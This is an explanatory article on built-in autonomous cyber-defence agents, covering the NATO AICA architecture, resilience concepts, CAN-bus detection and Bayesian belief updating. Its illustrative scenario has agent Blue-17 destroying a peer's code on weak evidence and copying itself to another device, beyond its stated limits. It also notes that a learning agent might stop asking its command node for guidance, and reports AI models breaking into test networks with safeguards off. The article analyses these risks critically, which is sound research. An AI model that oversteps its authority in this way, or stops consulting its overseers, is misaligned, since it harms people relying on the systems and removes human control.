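# Built-in autonomous agents for cyber defence: how they work and the risks of relying on them

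## What a built-in cyber-defence agent is and why it is wanted

A built-in cyber-defence agent is software that runs inside the system it protects and can decide and act there without outside permission. It watches the system continuously, and when an attacker gets in, it tries to contain the intrusion and restore the system to useful work. Most of the thinking about such agents comes from a NATO research group and the US Army Research Laboratory, which mainly wanted to protect vehicles, drones and other equipment that human defenders cannot reach in time. They called this kind of agent an Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA).

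A self-driving car on a motorway has several computers that steer it, brake it, read its sensors and report their own health to a remote monitoring centre. If malware (hostile software) infects one of these computers, it can cut the link to the centre before it interferes with the brakes or, worse, send false reports that all is well. The centre's analysts would then see either nothing or an apparently healthy car, and the passenger would have neither the skill nor the time to remove the malware. Any defence that acts in the next few seconds must therefore already be on board. Alexander Kott, chief scientist of the Army laboratory when he wrote much of this literature, bases his account of the agent on a similar case. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent* (Kott, 2023) assumes a single platform on which malware controls at least one computer and has disabled or is spoofing (faking) the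 communications.

### Compromise, security and resilience

Cyber security usually means preventing compromise, a state in which an attacker or malware controls or influences part of the system. Cyber resilience concerns what happens after a compromise. In *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It*, Kott and Linkov (2021) treat compromise as likely and ask how well the system recovers its functionality, which is the rate at which it accomplishes its mission. One of their examples is a major health services organisation that had to handle its data by hand for a long time after a ransomware attack. Another, which they find ironic, is TrickBot, a criminal network of hijacked computers that recovered quickly after competent specialists tried to dismantle it.

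Resilience also differs from risk. Regulators in the United States commonly calculate risk as threat times vulnerability times consequence. Linkov and Kott (2018), in *Fundamental Concepts of Cyber Resilience*, object that this calculation does not measure how well a system absorbs an attack or how quickly and completely it recovers. They also distinguish resilience from robustness. When the same unexpected attack hits two equally good systems, the more robust one loses less performance. If both lose the same amount, the more resilient one regains more of it in a given time. The two properties depend on each other, since a fragile system may be too badly damaged to recover.

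They argue that recovery is worth spending on because nobody can harden a system against every threat, except by keeping it off the internet. Even that would not protect a military vehicle that the enemy can capture and open up.

### Resilience by design and by intervention

Writers use "resilience by design" to mean at least three different things, which *Cyber Resilience* (Kott, Golan and colleagues, 2022; first published in the magazine *Computer* in 2021) distinguishes. The first is provable mission assurance, in which engineers build the system so that its intrinsic properties prevent an attacker from meaningfully degrading its mission. The protection is part of the working system, so there is no separate defender. The second is an autonomic response, in which some element of the system reacts to trouble by reflex, without reasoning. The third is a built-in agent, which observes, thinks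 and then acts. The last two overlap in practice, since Kott would have his agent fall back on simple "condition-action" rules whenever it has no time to deliberate.

On all three readings, the source of resilience lies inside the system. Resilience by intervention comes from an outside actor, as when a therapist helps a patient whose own ways of coping have failed. Kott and his co-authors distinguish design from intervention on two axes, integration and authority. Integration is how strongly the parts that produce resilience are linked to the parts that do the system's main work. Authority is the right to decide whether, when, where and how to act against a compromise. Tight integration and internal authority indicate design, and the opposite indicates intervention. Integration depends little on distance, because two functions can rely on each other constantly while running on computers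 thousands of miles apart.

The article tries these axes on three arrangements for a Ms Johnson, who gets about by self-driving car.

Suppose she buys a remote monitoring service, which is an example of resilience by intervention. The provider watches the car's cyber-health and alerts her to a compromise, and she takes the car to any repair shop she likes. She can switch providers when she finds a better price, and to them she is one customer among many, so integration is weak. The companies decide how and when to do the work, and may tell her they are too busy this week.

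Suppose instead that the car has a resident software agent, tailored to the car and to how its owner, Ms Johnson, uses it. The agent monitors the computers and networks, deals with compromises, and keeps the car drivable in the meantime. It asks for her approval where appropriate, but she is usually unavailable or unable to judge the matter, so it acts alone. This is resilience by design, because the agent is tightly integrated with the car and authority is internal. If the damage is more than the agent can repair, Ms Johnson has to find a specialist, and the case becomes one of intervention.

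In another scenario, Ms Johnson owns no car and calls a cab from Robo-Cab, which runs a fleet from a depot. A depot system monitors every car, safely disables any that appear compromised and sends out a response team. Every few hours, each car returns for a thorough check and, if needed, a fresh copy of its software. The article counts this as resilience by design too, because the system now consists of the fleet and its depot, and Ms Johnson is only a customer.

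That verdict is consistent, but it shows a limit of the scheme. Whether the depot counts as inside or outside the system depends on where one draws the boundary. Wherever it is drawn, a cab whose link malware has cut is as far from help as the car on the monitoring service. "By design" is therefore broader than "built-in agent", which also requires the decision-maker to reside in the machine it may have to rescue.

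Usage differs again in *Grand Challenges in Resilience* (Bagchi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes resilience by design from resilience by reaction. The latter means responding, reconfiguring or recovering while the system runs. Most of a built-in agent's work would be resilience by reaction.

In *Cyber Resilience*, a talk for systems engineers, Kott (2022) said that an on-board agent can respond immediately even when nobody outside can get through, but it has no further capabilities to call on. An external centre makes better use of its resources, but its help may come late. The *Computer* article recommends combining the two because relying on the agent alone has its own dangers.

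### Doers and watchers

Most computers already run defensive software. Kott calls most of these tools watchers and the agent a doer, a contrast from an article he wrote with Paul Théron in 2020. Watchers monitor traffic, check files, recognise malicious patterns and raise alerts. He concedes that they also take a few actions, such as blocking a suspicious connection or quarantining a file. But they rarely weigh several options against a stealthy intruder, carry out a response of many steps, or restore what the intruder has damaged. Analysts, incident responders and system administrators do that work today.

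A built-in cyber-defence agent responds to attacks itself. It may stop and start processes, reinstall software, cut connections, and destroy or quarantine programs and data. Kott's design gives it five functions for this, from sensing to learning. The agent also has to hide, because malware designed to counter such agents will look for it and try to destroy it first. In exceptional and well-specified conditions, it may copy itself to another friendly computer. Kott admits that this comes close to the disputed idea of a "good virus", but he rejects the label because the agent spreads only to machines that have authorised it.

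Mistakes can do more harm when a tool acts on what it detects. A false alarm, meaning a detection where there is no attack, wastes some of an analyst's time if the tool only watches, but an agent that acts on it may delete healthy software. Kott therefore puts the agent under rules of engagement, which are limits fixed in advance on which actions it may take, where, and under what conditions.

### The case for letting the agent act alone

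The best argument for a built-in agent is that a machine may lose contact with its central defenders. In conventional defence, sensors on each machine send data to a central place where analysts and powerful tools find the malware and direct the repair. Sophisticated malware may attack that link early. In war the enemy also jams it, and units limit their radio emissions to avoid being found. Kott and Linkov add that a tank or ground robot works close to the enemy, who may get physical access to it, so compromise is relatively likely. Soldiers aboard are busy staying alive and have no training in removing malware, and an unmanned vehicle has nobody aboard to do it.

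Members of the NATO group saw early that a built-in agent would have the fewest resources where it was needed most. The deployment chapter of *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) notes that agents in buildings and other fixed sites can expect ample power, processing capacity and connectivity, while agents on vehicles, soldiers or missiles will be short of all three. Hardware has improved since 2018, but a small drone still cannot carry as much computing equipment as a fixed site can hold.

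Another argument for built-in agents is speed. According to Kott and Linkov, human responders often take hours or even weeks to identify a compromise, isolate it, clean the equipment, reinstall software and restore data from backups. The Dutch research organisation TNO (2023) warns that attackers can launch an attack in seconds, while discovering and containing it might take days, weeks or months. That comparison is a little unfair to defenders, since launching an attack is quicker than completing one. A more useful measure is how long an intruder needs to do serious harm. This varies greatly, and may be hours on an office network but only a few seconds in a car at speed or a missile defence system, which is too short for any human team to respond.

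Finally, Kott argues that human experts are growing scarcer relative to the number of systems that need them. He offers no staffing figures, so the claim about the labour market rests on his word. He doesn't need figures for driverless machines, because they are meant to run with little or no human involvement and are unlikely to have a local human defender.

Attackers, meanwhile, can increasingly buy skilled work from AI models. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that experts build for the purpose. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, in every completed run and without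 human help. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders planted no route in. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and its quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. More important here, there were no active defenders. The result shows what defenders may now face, but not how the same attack would fare against a defensive agent or an alert human team with five hours to notice it.

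Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, but none of the weaknesses under attack is new. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a former threat intelligence analyst argues that criminals have automated their hacking for decades and that generative AI continues that trend. He may well be right, but even an old-fashioned automated attack on the car would move too fast for a human response team. The NCSC's Dave Chismon argues that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. He expects attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace, Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. This gives defenders a reason to want better agents, but also to be wary of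 assuming that they are ready.

### Where the idea comes from

Computer scientists have long borrowed ideas for built-in defence from living bodies. In the 1990s Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues at the University of New Mexico worked on computer immune systems, programs that learned a machine's normal behaviour and treated departures from it as foreign. In 2001 IBM proposed autonomic computing, in which systems would configure, repair and protect themselves. It was named after the autonomic nervous system, which regulates the heartbeat without conscious effort.

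*Six Potential Game-Changers in Cyber Security* (2015) listed self-adapting defence among the developments that could change the field, and cited promising work on phone software that patches its own code when it detects that it is behaving abnormally. The paper also cautioned that effective self-healing seemed to require machine intelligence "far ahead of what can be currently imagined", and that operators would want behaviour they could understand and predict.

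NATO set up its research group, IST-152, the following year. Participants at a workshop in Prague in October 2017 discussed questions that still organise the subject, including what data the agent could observe, how it would plan, and how to keep it from taking destructive actions. The group then published *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0* (2018), a general plan of the agent's parts for military networks. Kott (2018) predicted in *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense* that such agents would probably become the primary cyber fighters on future battlefields. The NATO project ended in 2020, and an international working group continued it. Much of the argument for the agent therefore comes from the people who proposed it.

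The NATO group described what an agent should do but not how to give it good judgement. Its members imagined agents ranging from programs with a fixed list of reactions to more capable systems that plan and learn. Two techniques now dominate attempts to build the more capable systems.

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a program by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In cyber defence, the training usually takes place in a simulated network. The program tries actions such as isolating a computer, loses points when the attacker gains ground, and gradually learns to prefer the actions that lose the fewest points. What it learns depends heavily on how closely the simulation matches a real network and how well the points reflect what its designers want.

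A large language model (LLM) is an AI model trained on huge amounts of text. It can read logs, reason in words and call software tools, so it can attempt a defensive task without first practising on the network it will defend. The models that broke into Zero Energy are LLMs.

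## How such an agent is put together

Reinforcement learning or a large language model can supply an agent's judgement, but the agent also needs to observe the machine, remember what it has seen and carry out its decisions. The NATO group set out these parts in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture. Release 2.0*. It adapted the design from a textbook model of an intelligent agent and called it an initial assumption. The group hoped that agents built to this design would work together even if different countries had bought them.

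The plan gives the agent five main functions: sensing its surroundings and working out their state, planning and selecting a response, consulting others when it can, executing the response, and learning from the outcome. Release 2.0 also names some support functions, such as stealth, but leaves monitoring of the agent's own security to later work.

### Twenty-eight seconds in the life of an agent

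*Features and Operation of an Autonomous Agent for Cyber Defense* (De Lucia, Newcomb and Kott, 2019) illustrates the functions with a hypothetical incident, which Release 2.0 reprints as "Twenty-Eight Seconds in the Life of an AICA". In it, three friendly agents, Blue-17, Blue-19 and Blue-23, each defend one battlefield device, such as an Android phone. A command node, Blue-C2, directs them when communications allow. Red-35 is enemy malware on Blue-17's device.

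| Time (seconds) | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Blue-17 is monitoring network traffic and scanning logs. |
| 0.1 | Red-35 infiltrates the device, and Blue-17 does not notice. |
| 0.2 | Red-35 begins work, and Blue-17 detects suspicious activity. |
| 0.22 | Blue-17 asks Blue-C2 for instructions. |
| 3 | Having had no answer, Blue-17 asks Blue-19 and Blue-23. |
| 5 | Both peers receive the message. |
| 10 | Blue-17 stops waiting and chooses another course. |
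| 12 | Blue-17 blocks or redirects Red-35's communications. |
| 23 | A reply arrives from Blue-23 with an invalid signature. |
| 28 | Blue-17 quarantines or destroys Blue-23's code. |
| 28.3 | Blue-17 copies itself onto Blue-23's device. |

De Lucia and colleagues warn that the durations only illustrate the flow of events and do not represent the speed of any real hardware or software. Still, Blue-17 waits for replies for nearly ten of the twelve seconds before it acts. The designers of a real agent would also have to decide how long it should wait, and an agent in a fast-moving car could not wait ten seconds.

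### Sensing and identifying the world state

The sensing function collects data about the agent's memory and software, the computer it defends and the network around it. It puts the data into a common format, combines related items and removes duplicates. It processes messages from friendly agents and the command node in the same way, because an enemy may use them to inject false data. It then outputs descriptors, which are formatted statements about the present, such as "this computer has opened a connection to that one".

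World state identification compares these descriptors with patterns that the agent has stored or learned. It classifies files and processes as friendly or hostile and looks for abnormal behaviour. It also checks whether the agent is running inside a debugger or an unfamiliar virtual machine, where an enemy may be analysing it. It then updates the world state, which is the agent's current estimate of the condition of the system, the attacker and itself. If this estimate indicates a problem, the function triggers planning.

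Blue-17 monitors network traffic with FAST-D, a detector that looks for known byte patterns and needs little computing power. It also searches the device's logs for signs such as failed logins and abnormal crashes. These methods detect Red-35's activity but not its arrival.

Another example in Release 2.0 leaves larger gaps. Malware enters a military vehicle's management system during maintenance, and the sensors record nothing. When the malware connects to the battle management system, the agent flags both systems as suspect. A failed integrity check then increases its confidence that the battle management system is compromised. The malware next moves to the communications system. The agent detects the attempt but records nothing when it succeeds, and the world state stays unchanged. Its planner would therefore continue to treat the communications system as only suspect while the enemy controlled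 it.

Sensing also carries a risk, because a program inside an operating system reads files through system calls (requests to the operating system), which malware may intercept. The NATO group therefore recommends that a stealthy agent sense only on demand, but admits that this could cut the agent off from outside orders.

### What the agent knows

Three data services supply the other functions with knowledge. They process data as well as store it.

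The world model describes the agent, the system and the likely threats, in both normal and degraded conditions. It includes lists of permitted behaviour, which the agent uses to detect anomalies. The group thinks most army systems can be given a good baseline because their operating parameters are precisely defined. An office network, where people install software and change their habits, would be harder to describe.

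The current state and history service records how far the world is from its intended state, along with past states and the effects of past actions. In a vehicle, it would hold network records, system logs, performance figures and an estimate of how likely each nearby device is to be compromised.

The world dynamics service holds rules about how states change. Given a starting state and an event or action, it predicts the likely end state, with a measure of confidence. Blue-17 would need this service to estimate what else might stop working if it blocked Red-35's traffic.

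An agent can build this knowledge itself, which makes the agent larger and uses more computing power, or load it from outside, which depends on periodic downloads. The group lists memory, processing and communication needs among the risks to stealth, since a large, active program is harder to hide.

### Planning and action selection

Planning takes in the problematic world state and a repertoire of possible actions, and works out what the agent could do. It uses two functions. For a world state *s*, *f*ₐ(*s*) gives the set of feasible actions. For a state *s* and an action *a*, *f*_w(*s*, *a*) gives the set of states that might follow, possibly with a probability for each. The planner applies *f*ₐ to the present state, *f*_w to each resulting action, *f*ₐ again to each predicted state, and so on. This builds a tree in which each path is a candidate plan.

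In the group's simplified example, an agent on a vehicle in combat finds that a system file has changed and detects a radio transmission it has never seen before. The function *f*ₐ returns three options: do nothing, shut down one radio, or shut down the entire computer system. The function *f*_w predicts that shutting down the radio may cause a weapon system to malfunction. Without that prediction, a planner might choose this option and disarm the vehicle during combat.

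With ten feasible actions at each step and three possible outcomes for each action, the tree has 30⁴, or 810,000, end points after four steps, so the planner must discard unpromising branches early. The group suggests preparing *f*ₐ and *f*_w in advance, as sets of rules or trained neural networks, and updating them when the vehicle is overhauled.

Action selection determines what must be done by comparing the proposed plans with the agent's goals and the system's technical limits, weighing effectiveness, speed and risk. It removes steps that do not fit the situation, adds precautions, and passes on an executable plan. The goals may conflict, since protecting the crew and completing the mission can call for different actions. The relative weight of the goals may also change during a mission.

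How the agent selects a plan depends on urgency. If the vehicle is parked and the attack is a familiar one that cannot succeed, the selector can wait for several plans and choose one that helps identify the attacker, such as by planting a fake password file. In combat, it takes one of the first plans available, such as restoring the changed file from a backup. After the first action, the planner makes a new plan based on what happened.

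Blue-17 is not confident in its detection of Red-35, so it isolates the malware in a honeypot, a decoy where it can watch the malware's behaviour. Yet when discussing the scenario, De Lucia and colleagues say that Blue-17 detected Red-35 with "a significant degree of assurance". A real agent would need a numerical measure of its confidence and a rule for how much confidence each action requires.

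### Collaboration and negotiation

The agent consults others when it cannot identify the world state, make a plan or choose an action well enough by itself. It uses its own knowledge and the messages it receives to produce a request, a warning or an agreed change of plan.

Agents discover and authenticate each other, then exchange lists of the services and computing capacity they can offer. One agent makes a proposal, which another can accept, reject or counter. They share only what the task requires, so that an enemy who captures one agent does not learn everything the others know.

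In an example from Release 2.0, Agent A finds malicious traffic coming from a service that Agent B also runs, and warns Agent B. Agent B may stop the service at once, finish its current plan first, agree to stop the service if Agent A takes over one of Agent B's tasks, or ignore the warning. Release 2.0 does not specify the negotiation protocol that would settle such a case.

An agent may ask the command node whether to delete a suspicious application, but if no reply comes, it must decide for itself. Blue-17 encrypts its request, splits it into small pieces, mixes them with ordinary traffic and sends them by different routes. The command node also changes its address on a schedule known to all the agents. These measures make the message harder to intercept, but do not ensure that it arrives.

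When Blue-23 finally replies, Blue-17 finds the signature invalid and concludes that its peer may be compromised. The invalid signature is weak evidence for this, because Red-35 might have forged the message to turn one defender against another, or a poor radio link might have corrupted it. Blue-17 acts against Blue-23 without checking further.

### Executing the plan and correcting it

Action execution uses the executable plan and the system's technical configuration to carry out each step in order. It has administrator privileges, so it can install and remove software, change user accounts, run virus scans and set up decoys. The NATO group wants every action to be atomic, meaning that it either finishes completely or has no effect. This prevents the agent from leaving a program half-installed, but does not prevent it from completing the wrong action.

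The agent monitors its plan in two ways while carrying it out. Execution monitoring checks whether each action is done, not done or done wrongly. Effects monitoring checks whether the surroundings have changed as intended. If either result is unsatisfactory, execution adjustment compares the plan with both sets of feedback. The agent may then carry out the action in another way or revise the plan. If it can do neither, it turns to other agents, the command node or a human operator.

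Suppose an agent finds an unexpected file and deletes it. A check confirms that the file is gone, so execution monitoring reports success. The agent then sees traffic to the enemy's control server, so the malware is still active somewhere else. Only effects monitoring would detect that the deletion had not stopped the malware. The group did not study how an agent should update a plan while carrying it out, particularly when other agents are carrying out parts of the same plan, so it regards the loop as unfinished.

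Blue-17's attack on Blue-23 also conflicts with the architecture's limits. The introduction to Release 2.0 allows destructive actions only on the computer where the agent runs, but Blue-23 runs on another device. Blue-17 can overwrite Blue-23 because software already installed on that device accepts Blue-17's cryptographic credentials. If the enemy controlled Blue-17, they could use the same access to replace healthy agents.

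### Learning

The learning function takes in the agent's actions, what the agent observed after each one, and some measure of how well things turned out. It produces changes to the agent's knowledge. Release 2.0 divides experience into episodes, each of which is a sequence of actions *a* and observations *e* followed by a value *V* for the final state:

*E* = ((*a*₁, *e*₁), (*a*₂, *e*₂), …, (*a*ₙ, *e*ₙ); *V*)

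One simple method is to look for a similar past case. Suppose the agent has taken actions 13 and 76, and its goal is a result worth at least 0.75. It finds a past episode in which actions 13, 76, 6 and 52 led to a value of 0.83, so it takes actions 6 and 52 next. The group admits that this sketch ignores imperfect matches. Another method is to train a neural network to predict the value of each possible next action from recent actions and observations. The agent then takes the action with the highest predicted value.

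Both methods depend on the values. An appendix offers a worked example in AGENTX, a proposed beginner's agent that manages honeypots on a cloud service. Its reward is

*R* = *a*(*H*/*S*) + *b*(*F*/*T*) + *c*(*J*/*W*)

where *H* is the number of attacks on honeypots and *S* the number on real servers. *F* is the computing resources that an action frees (negative if it uses them), and *T* is the total available. *J* counts justified calls for help and *W* counts false ones. The weights *a*, *b* and *c* set the importance of each term. The agent thus earns more when attackers waste their time on decoys, when it uses few resources and when it rarely calls for help without reason. But an agent that had never made a false call would have *W* = 0, and the last term would have no value. Even a small teaching example needs repair before anyone could train an agent on it.

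The group leaves open whether an agent should learn during a mission. It could rely on knowledge loaded beforehand, learn only to report back, or change its behaviour as it goes. The last option allows the fastest adaptation, but an agent in Blue-17's position might learn that asking the command node rarely helps and stop asking. Training also changes an agent, so the group calls for new ways to certify agents after they have learned.

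### One program or a team of agents

The same five functions can run in one program or in several, and Release 2.0 does not recommend an arrangement. In a society of specialists, one agent senses, another plans, and so on. If malware disables the planner, the process stops, and heavy traffic between the specialists could reveal them. In a swarm, every agent has all five functions and the agents respond jointly, but Release 2.0 does not explain how their collective judgement would arise. The third option is an agent with all five functions that defends its own territory and contacts others only when it needs to, as Blue-17 does.

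Designers must also decide which agent is in charge when several share a vehicle. A master agent can make all the decisions and send orders to simple clients, but it is then a single point of failure unless a client can take its place. Agents that organise themselves as equals can keep defending parts of the vehicle when others fail or lose contact, but coordinating them is more complicated. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* (2025) proposes using reinforcement learning to train such agents together. In *Towards a Multi-Agent Simulation of Cyber-attackers and Cyber-defenders Battles*, Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) built a simulator in which teams of attacking and defending agents fight each other.

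Paul Théron, who wrote the overview of the NATO architecture and worked on that simulator, favours building the defender as a team of cooperating agents. His MASCARA design, described in a chapter of *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber Defense Agent (AICA)* (Kott, 2023), assumes that each AICA is itself a multi-agent system, even though it looks like a single defender from outside. Théron also holds that the way an agent makes decisions strongly influences its architecture.

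An appendix Théron wrote for Release 2.0 suggests why, drawing on his study of a firefighter, Lieutenant A, who was caught in gunfire when three police officers tried to kill two attacking Rottweilers. In about five seconds, Lieutenant A made two rounds of decisions, and he drew on more mental resources in the second because he had fewer options. Théron wants agents to adapt in the same way. A component would use memory or request more data when its result was uncertain, and reflexes would take over under severe stress. Separate components that exchange messages could suit this better than a fixed sequence. But one firefighter's decisions over five seconds are weak evidence about software, and a single program can also vary the order of its steps.

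Kott likewise thinks an agent's modules should generally run across several processes or devices, or as a team. Vehicles may be an exception. Another appendix to Release 2.0 says their agents will probably sit at one central point, because officials would find it hard to approve intelligent behaviour spread across every subsystem.

### The monitor-analyse-plan-execute loop

TNO uses a simpler scheme. Ali and Fransen (2025), in *Set of ACR development guidelines*, describe autonomous cyber resilience as a subsystem inside a larger system, and the larger system need not be autonomous. They build the subsystem around MAPE-K, a loop IBM researchers devised for autonomic computing. The subsystem monitors the system, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes it, and all four steps draw on shared knowledge.

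Ali and Fransen say an autonomous system needs four capabilities, which they map onto the loop. Awareness belongs to monitoring and knowledge, decision-making to analysis and planning, and actuation (carrying out the chosen action) to execution. Adaptation, the ability to learn from outcomes, belongs to the whole loop.

Most of the NATO architecture fits MAPE-K easily. Its data services correspond to the shared knowledge, and its planning and execution functions correspond to the steps of the same names. World state identification falls partly under monitoring and partly under analysis. MAPE-K has no separate step for collaboration, so designers who start from it have to add rules for consulting peers and for acting when peers don't reply.

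TNO's framework is more useful for deciding whether to build an agent. Ali and Fransen see little benefit in autonomy unless the system has to change its behaviour and its environment is hard to predict. Otherwise, scripted rules are cheaper and easier to understand and maintain. Ali and Fransen also keep encryption, access control and redundancy outside the autonomous subsystem, although the subsystem depends on them. A small controller that always does the same job may need those protections and a reliable restart more than it needs a planner.

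### Where the agent sits

*Towards an Active, Autonomous and Intelligent Cyber Defense of Military Systems* (2018) allows for agents around a system, within it or patrolling across a network. A built-in agent must be within the system, where it can run as an ordinary program or in the kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory and hardware. It can also run in a hypervisor, the software that hosts virtual machines and sits beneath their operating systems, or on a separate processor with its own memory.

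| Place | What the agent can see | What it can change | What it can survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | Files, logs and traffic that the operating system shows it | Whatever its permissions allow | Weak malware; an attacker with administrator rights can stop or deceive it |
| Kernel | Nearly all activity on that computer | Nearly anything on that computer | Malware confined to ordinary programs, but not malware in the kernel |
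| Hypervisor | The memory, disks and traffic of each virtual machine, as raw data that it must interpret | Whole virtual machines, which it can pause, restore or replace | A compromised operating system in a virtual machine, but not a compromised hypervisor |
| Separate processor | Only the memory and connections that engineers have made available to it | Power, network links or stored software, if engineers have connected them | A compromise of the whole main computer, unless its own software or connections are vulnerable |

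An agent that runs closer to ordinary programs can more easily tell what they are doing, but malware can also reach it more easily. An agent on a separate processor is better protected, but it may detect a change in memory without identifying which program made it. Code in the kernel has the widest direct control, but a mistake there can crash the computer.

De Lucia and colleagues conclude that the agent must sit outside the operating system it protects, separated at the hardware level, because malware can disable antivirus software or feed it false information. They still want it on the same device, since a sensor elsewhere on the network could not inspect the device's files. Their claim that malware would be unable to detect such an agent or its actions is too strong. Blue-17 sends messages and diverts Red-35's traffic, and malware could notice these effects even if it never found the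 agent.

Designs often mix locations. AGENTX would run at the hypervisor level, but it needs small helper programs inside each virtual server to plant dummy files, and malware there could attack the helpers. AHEAD, a partly built agent described in Release 2.0, puts its decoys beside real services in containers, which isolate programs while sharing the host's kernel. AHEAD also uses access controls to limit the damage if an attacker takes over a decoy. A security chip can check the agent's software when the computer starts, but the group notes that this does not protect against attacks while the software is running.

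A vehicle has many computers, so even a well-protected agent on one of them can observe only part of the system. The NATO group requires the agent to observe and influence all the computing elements it protects, including those in sensors and actuators. That probably means placing helpers or more agents in several subsystems, which would make some of them easier to attack.

### The first prototype

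The international working group that took over from NATO spent 2021 building AICAproto21, the first prototype of the architecture. *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023) reports that the prototype could take in a sign of an attack and respond with a defensive action, the first and last steps of the process. The builders concentrated on the framework and tried only a limited range of scenarios. They left for future work the knowledge representation and automated reasoning that a planner needs to work out a response to an unfamiliar attack.

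The prototype consists of open-source software in containers, which made it quick to build and easy to scale. The code in aica-iwg's *aica-agent* includes a central manager, a graph database, and an emulated attacker and target. Its virtualised mode is only a stub for future expansion. Because containers share the host's kernel, this construction does not by itself provide the separation that De Lucia and colleagues call for.

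Blakely and colleagues warn that running many containers at once could burden a drone or weapons platform, and ask whether a single program written from scratch would save enough resources to justify the effort. This is a practical objection to building an agent as a team, at least on small machines. The researchers also had difficulty connecting the framework to different external systems in a general way.

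Progress was slower than the NATO group had hoped. In 2019, Release 2.0 allowed about two years for a first phase to develop knowledge-based planning and compare the agent's repair plans with those of experienced human defenders. Adaptive learning would take about three more years, and collaboration, stealth and trustworthiness another three or four. AICAproto21 came at the end of the first phase's two years, without the automated reasoning.

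Argonne National Laboratory, where Blakely works, describes a prototype that builds a knowledge graph, a map of how attack patterns, network traffic and target systems are related. Three of the six teams in a 2022 NATO exercise had access to the prototype. The laboratory says the prototype advises users on what to do next, so people still decide whether to act.

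## Observing the system and detecting a compromise

A built-in agent can respond to an attack only after detecting it. Malware usually hides, so the agent has to infer a compromise from small irregularities in data that comes almost entirely from healthy software. This is difficult even when the attacker does not try to falsify the data.

### From sensor to conclusion

An agent on a vehicle can use four kinds of data. Host events are events on one computer, such as a login, a crash or a change to a file. Network traffic shows which computers exchange data, and how much. Messages on the vehicle's internal network carry commands and readings between the small computers that control the engine, brakes and lights. Physical readings, such as temperature and speed, show how the vehicle is behaving.

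In most vehicles the internal network is a Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, on which every controller receives every message. A standard message has an 11-bit identifier, which sets its type and priority, and up to 8 bytes of data. Nothing in it proves who sent it. *CANMentor* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a malicious controller can therefore inject forged messages that other controllers may obey. The data is also hard to interpret. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) reports that manufacturers usually keep secret the files that explain which bits represent values such as speed or temperature.

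The detector that Liu and colleagues built, for example, turns each message into 76 numbers: the 11 bits of the identifier, the 64 bits of data and the time since the previous message. It then groups 64 consecutive messages into a window, because a single message gives too little context. A small neural network calculates how likely the window is to be normal or to contain each known type of attack, and the detector outputs the most likely label. An agent would combine that result with its other evidence to update the world state.

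Filtering the data first saves computing power, but it can also remove evidence. For example, an attacker can flood a CAN bus with identical high-priority messages. A filter that discarded duplicates without counting them would hide the attack from the rest of the agent.

### Signatures, anomalies and physics

Signature detection compares the data with descriptions of known attacks. It is quick and can identify the attack. A signature for flooding would match a burst of top-priority messages almost at once, but the agent would miss a forged engine-speed reading sent at a modest rate unless it had a signature for that too. The list of signatures also needs frequent updates, which a vehicle out of contact cannot receive.

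Anomaly detection builds a model of normal behaviour and flags departures from it, so it can detect attacks that nobody has described. One method that Koltai and colleagues tested learns which CAN identifiers normally follow one another. Injected messages disturb that order. In a masquerade attack, however, the intruder silences the real controller and sends forged messages in its place, with the same identifier and at the same rate. The order and timing barely change, so a detector that relies on them misses the attack. Detecting the forgery requires examining the data inside the messages or the electrical characteristics of the sender.

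The agent can also check whether the readings make physical sense together. If the speedometer shows 150 km/h while the engine is idling in first gear, at least one reading is wrong, even if the messages look normal.

*An Experimentation Infrastructure for Quantitative Measurements of Cyber Resilience* (Ellis, Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes an Army Research Laboratory test of a defence based on a physical reading. The researchers connected real vehicle controllers to a simulated military truck. Simulated malware stopped the fan controller from switching off the engine's cooling fan, which uses about 50 horsepower and cuts the torque available to the wheels by about a quarter. The truck's bonware, which is all the features that resist malware and undo its effects, monitored the coolant temperature. When the reading was abnormal, the bonware waited to make sure it was not a brief fluctuation,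 then reinstalled the controller's software.

In two runs, the truck's fuel efficiency became abnormal about 24 and 50 seconds after the attack began. The delay probably arose because the fan would have been running for part of that time anyway. A check on the truck's behaviour could not reveal the malware until the malware changed that behaviour, so it would never detect malware that only copied data or waited for a later order.

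### Holding a belief

The agent cannot observe a compromise directly, so it needs to keep a probability of compromise for each component and revise it as evidence arrives. If *C* means that a component is compromised and *E* is a new piece of evidence, Bayes' rule gives the revised probability:

*P*(*C* | *E*) = *P*(*C*) × *P*(*E* | *C*) / [*P*(*C*) × *P*(*E* | *C*) + *P*(not *C*) × *P*(*E* | not *C*)]

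In the vehicle scenario from Release 2.0, a failed integrity check raises the agent's confidence that the battle management system is compromised. The NATO group gives no numbers, but some invented ones show how the update works. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1%. The check fails on 80% of compromised systems, and also on 2% of healthy ones, perhaps because a file is damaged or someone updated it without telling the agent. The revised probability is

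(0.01 × 0.80) / (0.01 × 0.80 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.008 / 0.0278 ≈ 0.29

One failed check has made a compromise 29 times as likely, yet the system is still probably healthy.

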